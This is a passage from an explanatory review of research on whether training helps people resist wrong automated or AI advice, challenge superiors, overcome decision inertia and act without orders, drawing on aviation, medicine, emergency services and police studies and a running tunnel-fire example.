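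Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice equally often, in 45.1% of rounds for civilians and 44.4% for cadets. They say they analysed only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but they seem to have included rounds in which it agreed. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine kinds of round involved AI advice, so the expected number of easier rounds with AI advice is 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 for the civilians and 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 for the cadets. The analysis included 1,592 and 516, which is about what we would expect if it covered all of those rounds. If so, someone who was right from the start, and kept that answer when the AI confirmed it, was counted as rejecting correct advice. In that case, we can't tell from these figures whether the cadets' resistance to bad advice came with a reluctance to take good advice.

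Even the clearer result, on wrong advice, does not show that training made the difference, because nobody was assigned to West Point at random. The academy selects its cadets, who have also chosen a military career, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The civilians came from several countries and took the survey three years earlier, before many people had much experience of AI. Kahn and colleagues reply, correctly, that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about AI, but deciding whether to believe an AI might. On balance, the civilians agreed that AI is more accurate than people, and the cadets disagreed.

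The cadets were also much better at the task. In five practice rounds without a time limit, they were right 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the civilians. There were only two possible answers, so the civilians did hardly better than chance and had little reason to prefer their own judgement to the AI's. The adjustment for practice scores does not fully account for this difference in ability, because a score out of five is a crude measure. Someone who guesses every time will get at least four right about 19% of the time.

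If learning about AI explained the gap, people who knew more about it should have followed wrong advice less often, but a person's background in AI made no significant difference in the adjusted analysis. This is evidence against the idea that West Point's lessons on AI protected the cadets. It isn't decisive, because an analysis that looks for a straight-line relationship could miss a curved one. Horowitz and Kahn had found a curve resembling the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little are the most overconfident.

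One difference between the cadets and the matched civilians looks like something training might teach. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to the civilians. It had no bearing on whether the advice was right in this experiment, but outside the laboratory it would be sensible to consider how well an adviser has been tested.

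### Haste and the time since training

An operator may need to use what they learned in a hurry, months or years later. These studies come nowhere near testing that.

| Study | What people received | Time allowed | When the test came |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skitka | Explanation of the errors | Ten seconds for a gauge event | Same session |
| Bahner and colleagues | Practice with missed alarms | Until a reading became extreme | Same day, over 100 minutes |
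| Reichenbach and colleagues | One early false diagnosis | No fixed limit, but a clock counted up from each fault | Half an hour or two hours later |
| Vicente and Matute | A written warning | Not varied | Same short session |
| Kupfer and colleagues | A warning or a message about responsibility | Ten minutes for each job | Immediately |
| Kahn and colleagues | A military education | Ten or seven seconds | During that education |

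Several of these tasks involved some time pressure, but none of the studies tested whether training helps more or less under a short time limit than under a long one. If people skip checks because they lack the attention for them, knowing that the panel can be wrong will not give a hurried operator any more attention, and training should help least in the emergencies where it is most needed. But practice may make a check quick enough to complete even under a deadline. The students who checked more after an early failure, without taking measurably longer, offer a little support for this.

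A direct test would randomly assign operators to practise with a panel that sometimes fails or with one that never does. It would then give both groups correct and incorrect recommendations under short and long time limits, and test them again after several months.

The delay matters because the effect of the training gradually fades as the machine keeps giving correct results. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from one false one. A tunnel fire panel tested every week would reach 20 correct results in less than five months. If operators eventually check less as their trust returns, their regular drills would need staged failures, including some in which the panel indicates the wrong end of the tunnel.

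## Training people to speak up and act without orders

Training can make people more likely to challenge a superior, at least in simulations, and practice seems to work better than lectures alone. But two randomised trials of short training sessions found no effect, and researchers have not shown that such training prevents accidents. There is less evidence about teaching people to act without direction, which is a different skill. A first officer who has learned to say "we're too low" may still not take the controls from a captain who doesn't answer.

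### What crew resource management teaches

Airlines began teaching crew resource management around 1980, after several accidents in which crews had worked together badly. The first courses borrowed heavily from management training. Later ones concentrated on the crew's work, such as holding briefings, dividing up tasks in an emergency, watching each other's actions and speaking up when something looks wrong. The training teaches junior crew members to comment and captains to invite their comments.

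*Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, by Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues, describes crew resource management training as one part of an organisation's strategy for managing error. It also describes how professional, organisational and national cultures influence the cockpit. A course that tells first officers to challenge captains will probably achieve little at an airline that makes life difficult for those who do.

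Much of the teaching on challenges covers how to word them. If a tunnel operator says only "there's a lot of smoke on camera six," the supervisor has to work out what that implies. The operator can instead give the evidence and ask for a decision: "The panel says the fire is in the east, but I can see smoke in the west. Should we reverse the fans?" Trainers call this combination advocacy and inquiry.

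KevinMD (2013), a blog by doctors, describes an operation in which the patient's blood pressure had dropped. A doctor asked the surgeon whether the patient might still be bleeding. The patient was not, but the question led the surgeons to look, and they found a retractor blocking the flow of blood back to the heart. So someone who speaks up can be wrong about the cause and still help, if the other person checks.

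The "two-challenge rule" covers what to do when the other person does not check. A junior who gets no adequate answer raises the concern again and, if that fails too, takes over or gets someone who can. The rule settles in advance when to stop deferring, which is hard to judge during an emergency. It may also make taking over or getting help socially easier, since the junior can say they were following the rule.

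The order of the steps matters because training will also produce mistaken challenges. Suppose a supervisor makes 100 decisions, five of them wrong. After training, a junior challenges 80% of the wrong decisions, up from 40%, but also 10% of the right ones, up from 2%. The junior therefore challenges two more wrong decisions and about eight more right ones. The extra challenges are worthwhile if each takes ten seconds and the supervisor then decides correctly, but not if the junior overrules the supervisor every time.

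### Effects on attitudes, behaviour and accidents

Evaluations of crew resource management usually look for effects on trainees' reactions, learning and behaviour, and on the organisation's safety. *Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts from aviation. Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and changed their behaviour in the desired direction.

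An update, *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), covered 28 accounts from aviation, medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power, and was less encouraging. Trainees still reacted well, but the effects on learning and behaviour were mixed, and the reviewers could not establish whether the training had improved safety. In 2008, a meta-analysis of 16 evaluations by Paul O'Connor and colleagues found large effects on attitudes and behaviour, and a medium effect on knowledge.

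The courses teach many skills, so even a large effect on behaviour doesn't show that juniors challenge their seniors more. A crew can improve its score by giving better briefings while the first officer stays as quiet as before.

The evidence that this training reduces accidents is weaker still. *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) examined the training in US naval aviation. Aviators thought it useful, had positive attitudes to what it taught and generally knew the material. But the paper found no good evidence that the training affected the mishap rate between 1997 and 2007.

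The training could still have prevented some mishaps, but any benefit would be hard to detect. Suppose a fleet would normally have ten accidents from poor teamwork in a decade, and training prevents three of them. Even without training, the fleet would have seven or fewer such accidents in about 22% of decades by chance. Once every crew has taken the course, there is also no untrained group for comparison.

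### Practice and lectures

*Training Team Performance-Related Assertiveness* (Smith-Jentsch, Salas and Baker, 1996) compared ways of teaching assertiveness to sixty college students. Some training aimed to change their attitudes, and some aimed to build their skills. Both kinds improved students' attitudes towards speaking up in a team, but only students who had practised and received feedback behaved more assertively.

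*Training Team Performance-related Assertiveness* defines assertiveness by what people do in a team, including stating and maintaining an opinion, pointing out possible problems, offering solutions, asking for help and initiating action. Initiating action comes close to acting without orders, though the students were doing a laboratory task and had no career to risk. The researchers also observed that lectures remain tempting because they are cheap and many instructors are uncomfortable running role-plays and criticising people's performance.

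A questionnaire given at the end of a lecture could therefore make a useless course look successful. Something like this happened with a programme for newly qualified doctors described in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020). The doctors watched videos in which senior physicians recalled their own difficulties with speaking up as interns. Those questioned after the training had more positive attitudes to speaking up to seniors than those questioned before it, but behaviour in exercises with simulated patients did not significantly improve.

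*Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (Chen, Wu and Kang, 2023) reviewed 11 studies and found that training improved nurses' behaviour but not their attitudes or confidence. Perhaps many of the nurses already believed they should speak up but didn't know how. The successful programmes had structured content, used several teaching methods and allowed enough time.

O'Donovan and McAuliffe's review covered 14 attempts to encourage healthcare staff to speak up, or to make them feel safe doing so. The results were mixed, and few of the studies used objective measures. After one course, 78% of participants believed they were better able to question people in authority. The hospital also recorded far fewer near misses and serious events that needed investigation, but these records depend partly on what staff choose to report.

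In another study in the review, Thomas and colleagues taught teamwork and then observed participants in a simulated resuscitation. Those taught teamwork asked more questions, shared more information and asserted themselves more often than the control group. Because the study observed behaviour and had a control group, it is better evidence that teaching can change what people do under pressure, although asking more questions is easier than telling a consultant to stop.

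### Trials of speaking up to doctors

Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught the two-challenge rule to trainee anaesthetists during simulated operations. The trainees challenged their superiors more often after the teaching than before, but some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt. O'Donovan and McAuliffe add that the researchers had told participants they would get opportunities to practise speaking up, and had expected them to do much better than they did.

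A randomised trial with experienced doctors found no significant effect from a workshop on speaking up. For *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer and colleagues recruited 71 practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions. They randomly assigned 35 to attend the 50-minute workshop before a simulated operation and 36 to attend it afterwards. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each caused a problem that the participant should have raised. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to any of the three problems.

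The groups were so small that the trial could easily have missed an improvement of 20 percentage points. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that an hour's teaching will transform experienced staff. Trainees may also be easier to change, since they have had less time to form habits in dealing with colleagues.

The participants' choice of whom to challenge casts doubt on the idea that rank is the main obstacle to speaking up. According to O'Donovan and McAuliffe, people in both studies were less likely to speak up to the nurse, who did not outrank them. In the Boston trial, only 25% spoke up to the other anaesthetist, who was their equal. Participants in that trial most often said they were held back by uncertainty about the problem, stereotypes of others on the team, knowing the person, respect for experience and fear of repercussions. Training people to be braver with superiors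 addresses only some of these obstacles.

### The school with a mentor

*A multi-institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* followed students for longer. It took place in 2022 at two Canadian colleges that train respiratory therapists. All the students learned in class to say that they were concerned, that they were uncomfortable and that there was a safety issue. About half, chosen at random, also practised with an online game in which they had to persuade a doctor to treat an asthma patient properly.

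About two weeks later, each student walked in on an anaesthetist who was failing to get a breathing tube into a patient who was getting worse. The anaesthetist ignored the first challenge and answered the second by saying that the responsibility was ultimately theirs. To pass, a student had to make three clear, direct challenges. About six months after the online practice, the students faced a different doctor, who broke sterile procedure while inserting a line into an artery.

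| Group | Challenged successfully after two weeks | Challenged successfully after six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online practice | 18 of 23 (78%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| No online practice | 19 of 27 (70%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| First college, both groups | 19 of 20 (95%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Second college, both groups | 18 of 30 (60%) | 9 of 22 (41%) |

The online practice made no significant difference at either point, but the difference between the colleges after two weeks was large and unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers asked around and learned that an instructor at the first college had been practising challenges with students since the start of their course, which nobody at the second college had done.

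The researchers conclude that people need continuing mentorship to learn something this difficult. That is plausible and fits the finding that practice with feedback changes behaviour. But they looked for an explanation after seeing the results, and any other difference between the two colleges could have produced the gap. Some students at the first college also took the six-month test in pairs, which may have made it easier to object. A proper test would randomly assign mentors to more colleges.

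Students were less likely to challenge the doctor after six months, but they had not necessarily forgotten their training. Nine of the 25 students who had passed the first test and returned for the second did not pass again. The second test was less obviously an emergency, and they had to notice what the doctor was doing while they looked after a ventilator.

Many students did not notice the doctor's mistakes. The doctor used unclean gloves, put the line down on a pad that was not sterile, then threw it into a bin and took it out again. Some students seemed to look straight at these mistakes but could not remember them afterwards, although nearly all could explain why they were wrong. The people in Reichenbach's experiment who looked up the right readings without taking them in had much the same problem. Teaching someone what to say to a superior won't help if they have not seen the mistake.

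### Seniors who can hear a hint

Most of this training makes juniors responsible for speaking up. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, a simulation study of obstetric teams, gives a reason to train seniors too. In the simulation, a team leader made poor decisions, and junior members hinted at their concerns or said nothing. They most often said this was because the patient was awake and could hear them.

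That may be a considerate reason for speaking indirectly, and a leader who recognised the hint could respond without alarming the patient. In a fast emergency, though, the leader may be too busy to work out what the hint means. Asking "what am I missing?" takes the leader only a few seconds and removes the need for hints. The experiment with encouraging and discouraging surgeons suggests that this sort of invitation can make people, or at least medical students, much more likely to speak up.

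How seniors behave after an exercise may also matter. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe research by Dufresne on anaesthesia teams discussing a simulated crisis. Team members felt less safe speaking openly when the discussion leader judged their performance negatively. Instructors who want juniors to challenge people should therefore be careful how they criticise those who did not.

### Decision inertia

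Someone in charge of an emergency has nobody to challenge but may still fail to act. Power (2015), in *Cognition in crisis*, observed that critics of emergency responses complain most often about failures to act, rather than poor decisions. Power and fellow psychologist Laurence Alison attribute some of these failures to "decision inertia", which *Decision inertia in critical incidents* defines as continued deliberation over the options when no further useful information is available. People assess the situation, think of options, evaluate them and start again, sometimes until it is too late to act.

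Suppose a fire starts in the middle of the tunnel, with 20 people trapped to the west and 15 to the east. Blowing the smoke east would save the 20, and blowing it west would save the 15. If each minute of delay reduces the number who can be saved by 15%, an operator who takes two minutes to choose correctly saves about 14 people on average, while one who immediately makes the worse choice saves 15.

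Inertia differs from waiting for direction because an inert operator already has permission to act but cannot settle on what to do. An operator who is waiting would act if the supervisor said "go ahead". Inertia also differs from avoiding the decision, since an inert operator is working hard on it.

In *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences*, Power and Alison interviewed 31 British police, fire and ambulance commanders about difficult decisions. The commanders wanted to save lives but also to prevent harm, including harm to their own staff. They imagined the bad consequences of both going in and holding back, and kept going back and forth between them. They said that experience and their responsibility as commanders gave them the confidence to stop deliberating.

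Those explanations come from people with an average of 24 years' service who volunteered to discuss their decisions, and a commander who had frozen disastrously might not have come forward. Other research in realistic settings, however, has found that people in positions of power are at greater risk of redundant deliberation. Telling the tunnel operator "you're in charge" could therefore stop the operator from waiting for orders but leave them stuck between two bad options.

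In *Decision inertia*, Alison, Power and colleagues (2015) looked for such inertia in a two-day simulation of a large aircraft crashing over a city, with 194 participants from 14 agencies. Inertia appeared when a problem had no deadline, involved several agencies and lacked an overall goal. The agencies then communicated less with each other and collected information they did not need. Because these conditions occurred together, the exercise can't show which of them mattered most. But it suggests that a short deadline can sometimes prompt people to act, while an open-ended crisis gives them time to keep deliberating.

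Based on the exercise, a digest by the British Psychological Society suggests setting clear strategic goals and creating artificial deadlines where there are no real ones. The goals also have to be compatible. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, points out that the emergency services' shared decision model sets commanders two goals, saving life and reducing harm. These conflict when saving casualties means endangering firefighters, and the model leaves commanders deliberating between them.

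In *Virtue, choice, and storytelling*, May, Palace and colleagues (2025) put 119 people through an emergency in an immersive simulation. Those who heard grim accounts of the consequences showed less decision inertia. People who tended to rely on intuition showed more inertia, while a tendency to think analytically did not significantly predict it. This is a little surprising if overthinking causes inertia.

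May and colleagues recommend using such accounts in emergency training. But the experiment tested only the effect of a story, so it doesn't show whether a course would still affect people months later. Frightening people with the consequences of delay could also make them act when they should wait. Power and Alison still considered it an open question whether training in these trade-offs would make commanders faster and more flexible.

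### Practising for surprises

People may also hesitate because the emergency does not look like the one they practised. In an experiment at Delft University of Technology, twenty airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft that most of them did not know well. Half knew before each set of exercises what would fail and how to respond, and repeated the same exercises in blocks. For the other half, the researchers mixed up the failures, varied the wind and timing, and initially said only that something would go wrong.

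Both groups then had to fly a circuit at another airport. One engine gradually lost power after the pilots began their take-off, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. They had practised with each fault separately, but nobody had shown them how to land with both.

Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control of the aircraft. The pilots with unpredictable practice had been slower to identify the failures during training, so an instructor who judged the methods by progress in training might well have picked the worse one.

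The benefit did not extend to another test, in which the airspeed indicator gave false readings. Neither group had practised for this failure, and the two did about equally well. Similarly, failure-exposure training makes people more careful mainly about the kind of failure they have met. The pilots also took the tests soon after about half an hour of flying practice, so the experiment did not measure what they would remember months later.

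The pilots flew alone and knew they had to respond, so the experiment shows that unpredictable practice can help people work out what to do, but not that it stops them waiting for somebody else to act. A tunnel crew could train for both with a drill in which the fire starts in an unfamiliar place and the supervisor doesn't answer the phone.

### Teaching bystanders about bystanders

Knowing why groups fail to act seems to help people act. In 1978, Arthur Beaman and colleagues tested students who had learned about the bystander research. Two weeks later, in a seemingly unrelated situation, they came across someone who appeared to need help while another person did nothing. About 43% of them helped, compared with 25% of students who had not had the lesson.

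The lesson was cheap and its effect lasted two weeks, but more than half of the students who received it still did not help. The lesson probably works best when people take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, as the students in the smoky waiting room did.

Skill may also protect people from the influence of passive companions. In an experiment by Robert Cramer and colleagues (1988), nurses and other students heard a workman fall from a ladder. A passive companion made the other students less likely to help but had little effect on the nurses. Lance Shotland and William Heinold (1985) staged an accident in which a victim appeared to be bleeding badly. Students who had taken a first-aid course were no more likely to step in than those who had not, but they gave more effective help.

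These results are compatible if nurses act both because they know how to help and because helping is their job. A first-aid course teaches people the skill but doesn't make helping their job. Nurses also chose to look after people, so they may have been more likely to help even before their training. A tunnel operator has both the skill and the job, so nurses are a better comparison than people who took a first-aid course, but only if the operator understands that starting the fans is their job even when the supervisor is away.

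### Police who go in without waiting

In 1999, two students killed 12 other students and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado. The first police officers to arrive mostly contained the area and waited for a specialist team, as they had been trained to do. American police forces then began training ordinary officers to go in and confront an active shooter immediately. Early courses generally taught officers to form a small team first, and many later ones also prepare officers to enter alone.

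The case for training police officers to go in without waiting for a specialist team rests mainly on how fast shootings happen. A 2014 FBI study examined 160 active-shooter incidents in the United States. Of the 63 whose length the researchers could establish, 44 ended within five minutes, usually too soon for a specialist team to arrive. This is a good argument for the policy, but it doesn't show that the training makes officers go in. Testing that would require comparing how trained and untrained officers behave.

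The Uvalde school district's police had held active-shooter training about two months before the attack, but officers still waited in the corridor. A course can teach officers how to move towards gunfire without ensuring that they will recognise when to do it or be willing to. Exercises that suddenly change from a barricaded suspect to an active shooter would at least test whether officers recognise the change.

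Going in quickly is also dangerous. In the FBI study, police suffered casualties in 21 of the 45 incidents in which they had to engage the shooter. In 2018, a sheriff's sergeant and a highway patrol officer promptly entered a bar in Thousand Oaks, California, where a gunman was killing people. The gunman shot the sergeant several times, but investigators found that the fatal bullet came from the patrol officer's rifle. A policy of immediate entry can still save lives overall, but an evaluation of it has to count deaths like this one as well as deaths from waiting.

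### Orders that explain the purpose

Mission command, which developed largely in the Prussian and German armies, is an older way of preparing people to act without their commander. The commander explains the purpose and limits of an operation, then lets subordinates decide how to achieve that purpose. If the situation changes and they can't reach the commander, they may depart from their orders to serve that purpose. The US Army and other Western forces have adopted mission command in their official doctrine.

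Mission command doctrine describes how soldiers ought to behave, and the evidence that it works comes mostly from military history and experience rather than controlled trials. Armies that won battles using mission command may also have had better officers, more practice together or weaker opponents. The aircraft-crash exercise offers some indirect support, since inertia appeared where people lacked an overall goal, but it did not compare mission command with other ways of giving orders.

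For the tunnel, a supervisor might say, "Keep the smoke away from anyone who can't get out. Don't blow it towards a fire crew. If I haven't answered within 20 seconds, go ahead without me." The first two sentences give the operator a purpose and a limit, which help in choosing between options. The last gives permission to act and a deadline, so the operator doesn't keep waiting for an answer. Power and Alison likewise recommend that people in emergencies have concrete goals and know in advance what they will do in particular circumstances. Psychologists have mostly tested these if-then plans on ordinary goals, such as exercising, so the plans may work less well in a burning tunnel.

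The instructions would also have to cover what to do when goals conflict. An instruction to protect everyone doesn't help an operator who has to send smoke over somebody. CREST suggests that the emergency services keep each other informed of their separate, changing priorities instead of using one joint decision model. The fire service could then act on its own priorities without agreeing on every goal with the ambulance service, but this would depend on communication, which often fails in emergencies.

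When several people can act without orders, they may work against each other. Suppose an operator at each end of the tunnel controls half the fans. Each is right about where the fire is 85% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and each acts immediately. They will choose opposite directions in about 26% of fires. If both rely on the same misleading camera, they will disagree less often but be wrong together more often. Giving one operator control of all the fans would prevent the disagreements, as long as the other can take over when that person doesn't respond.
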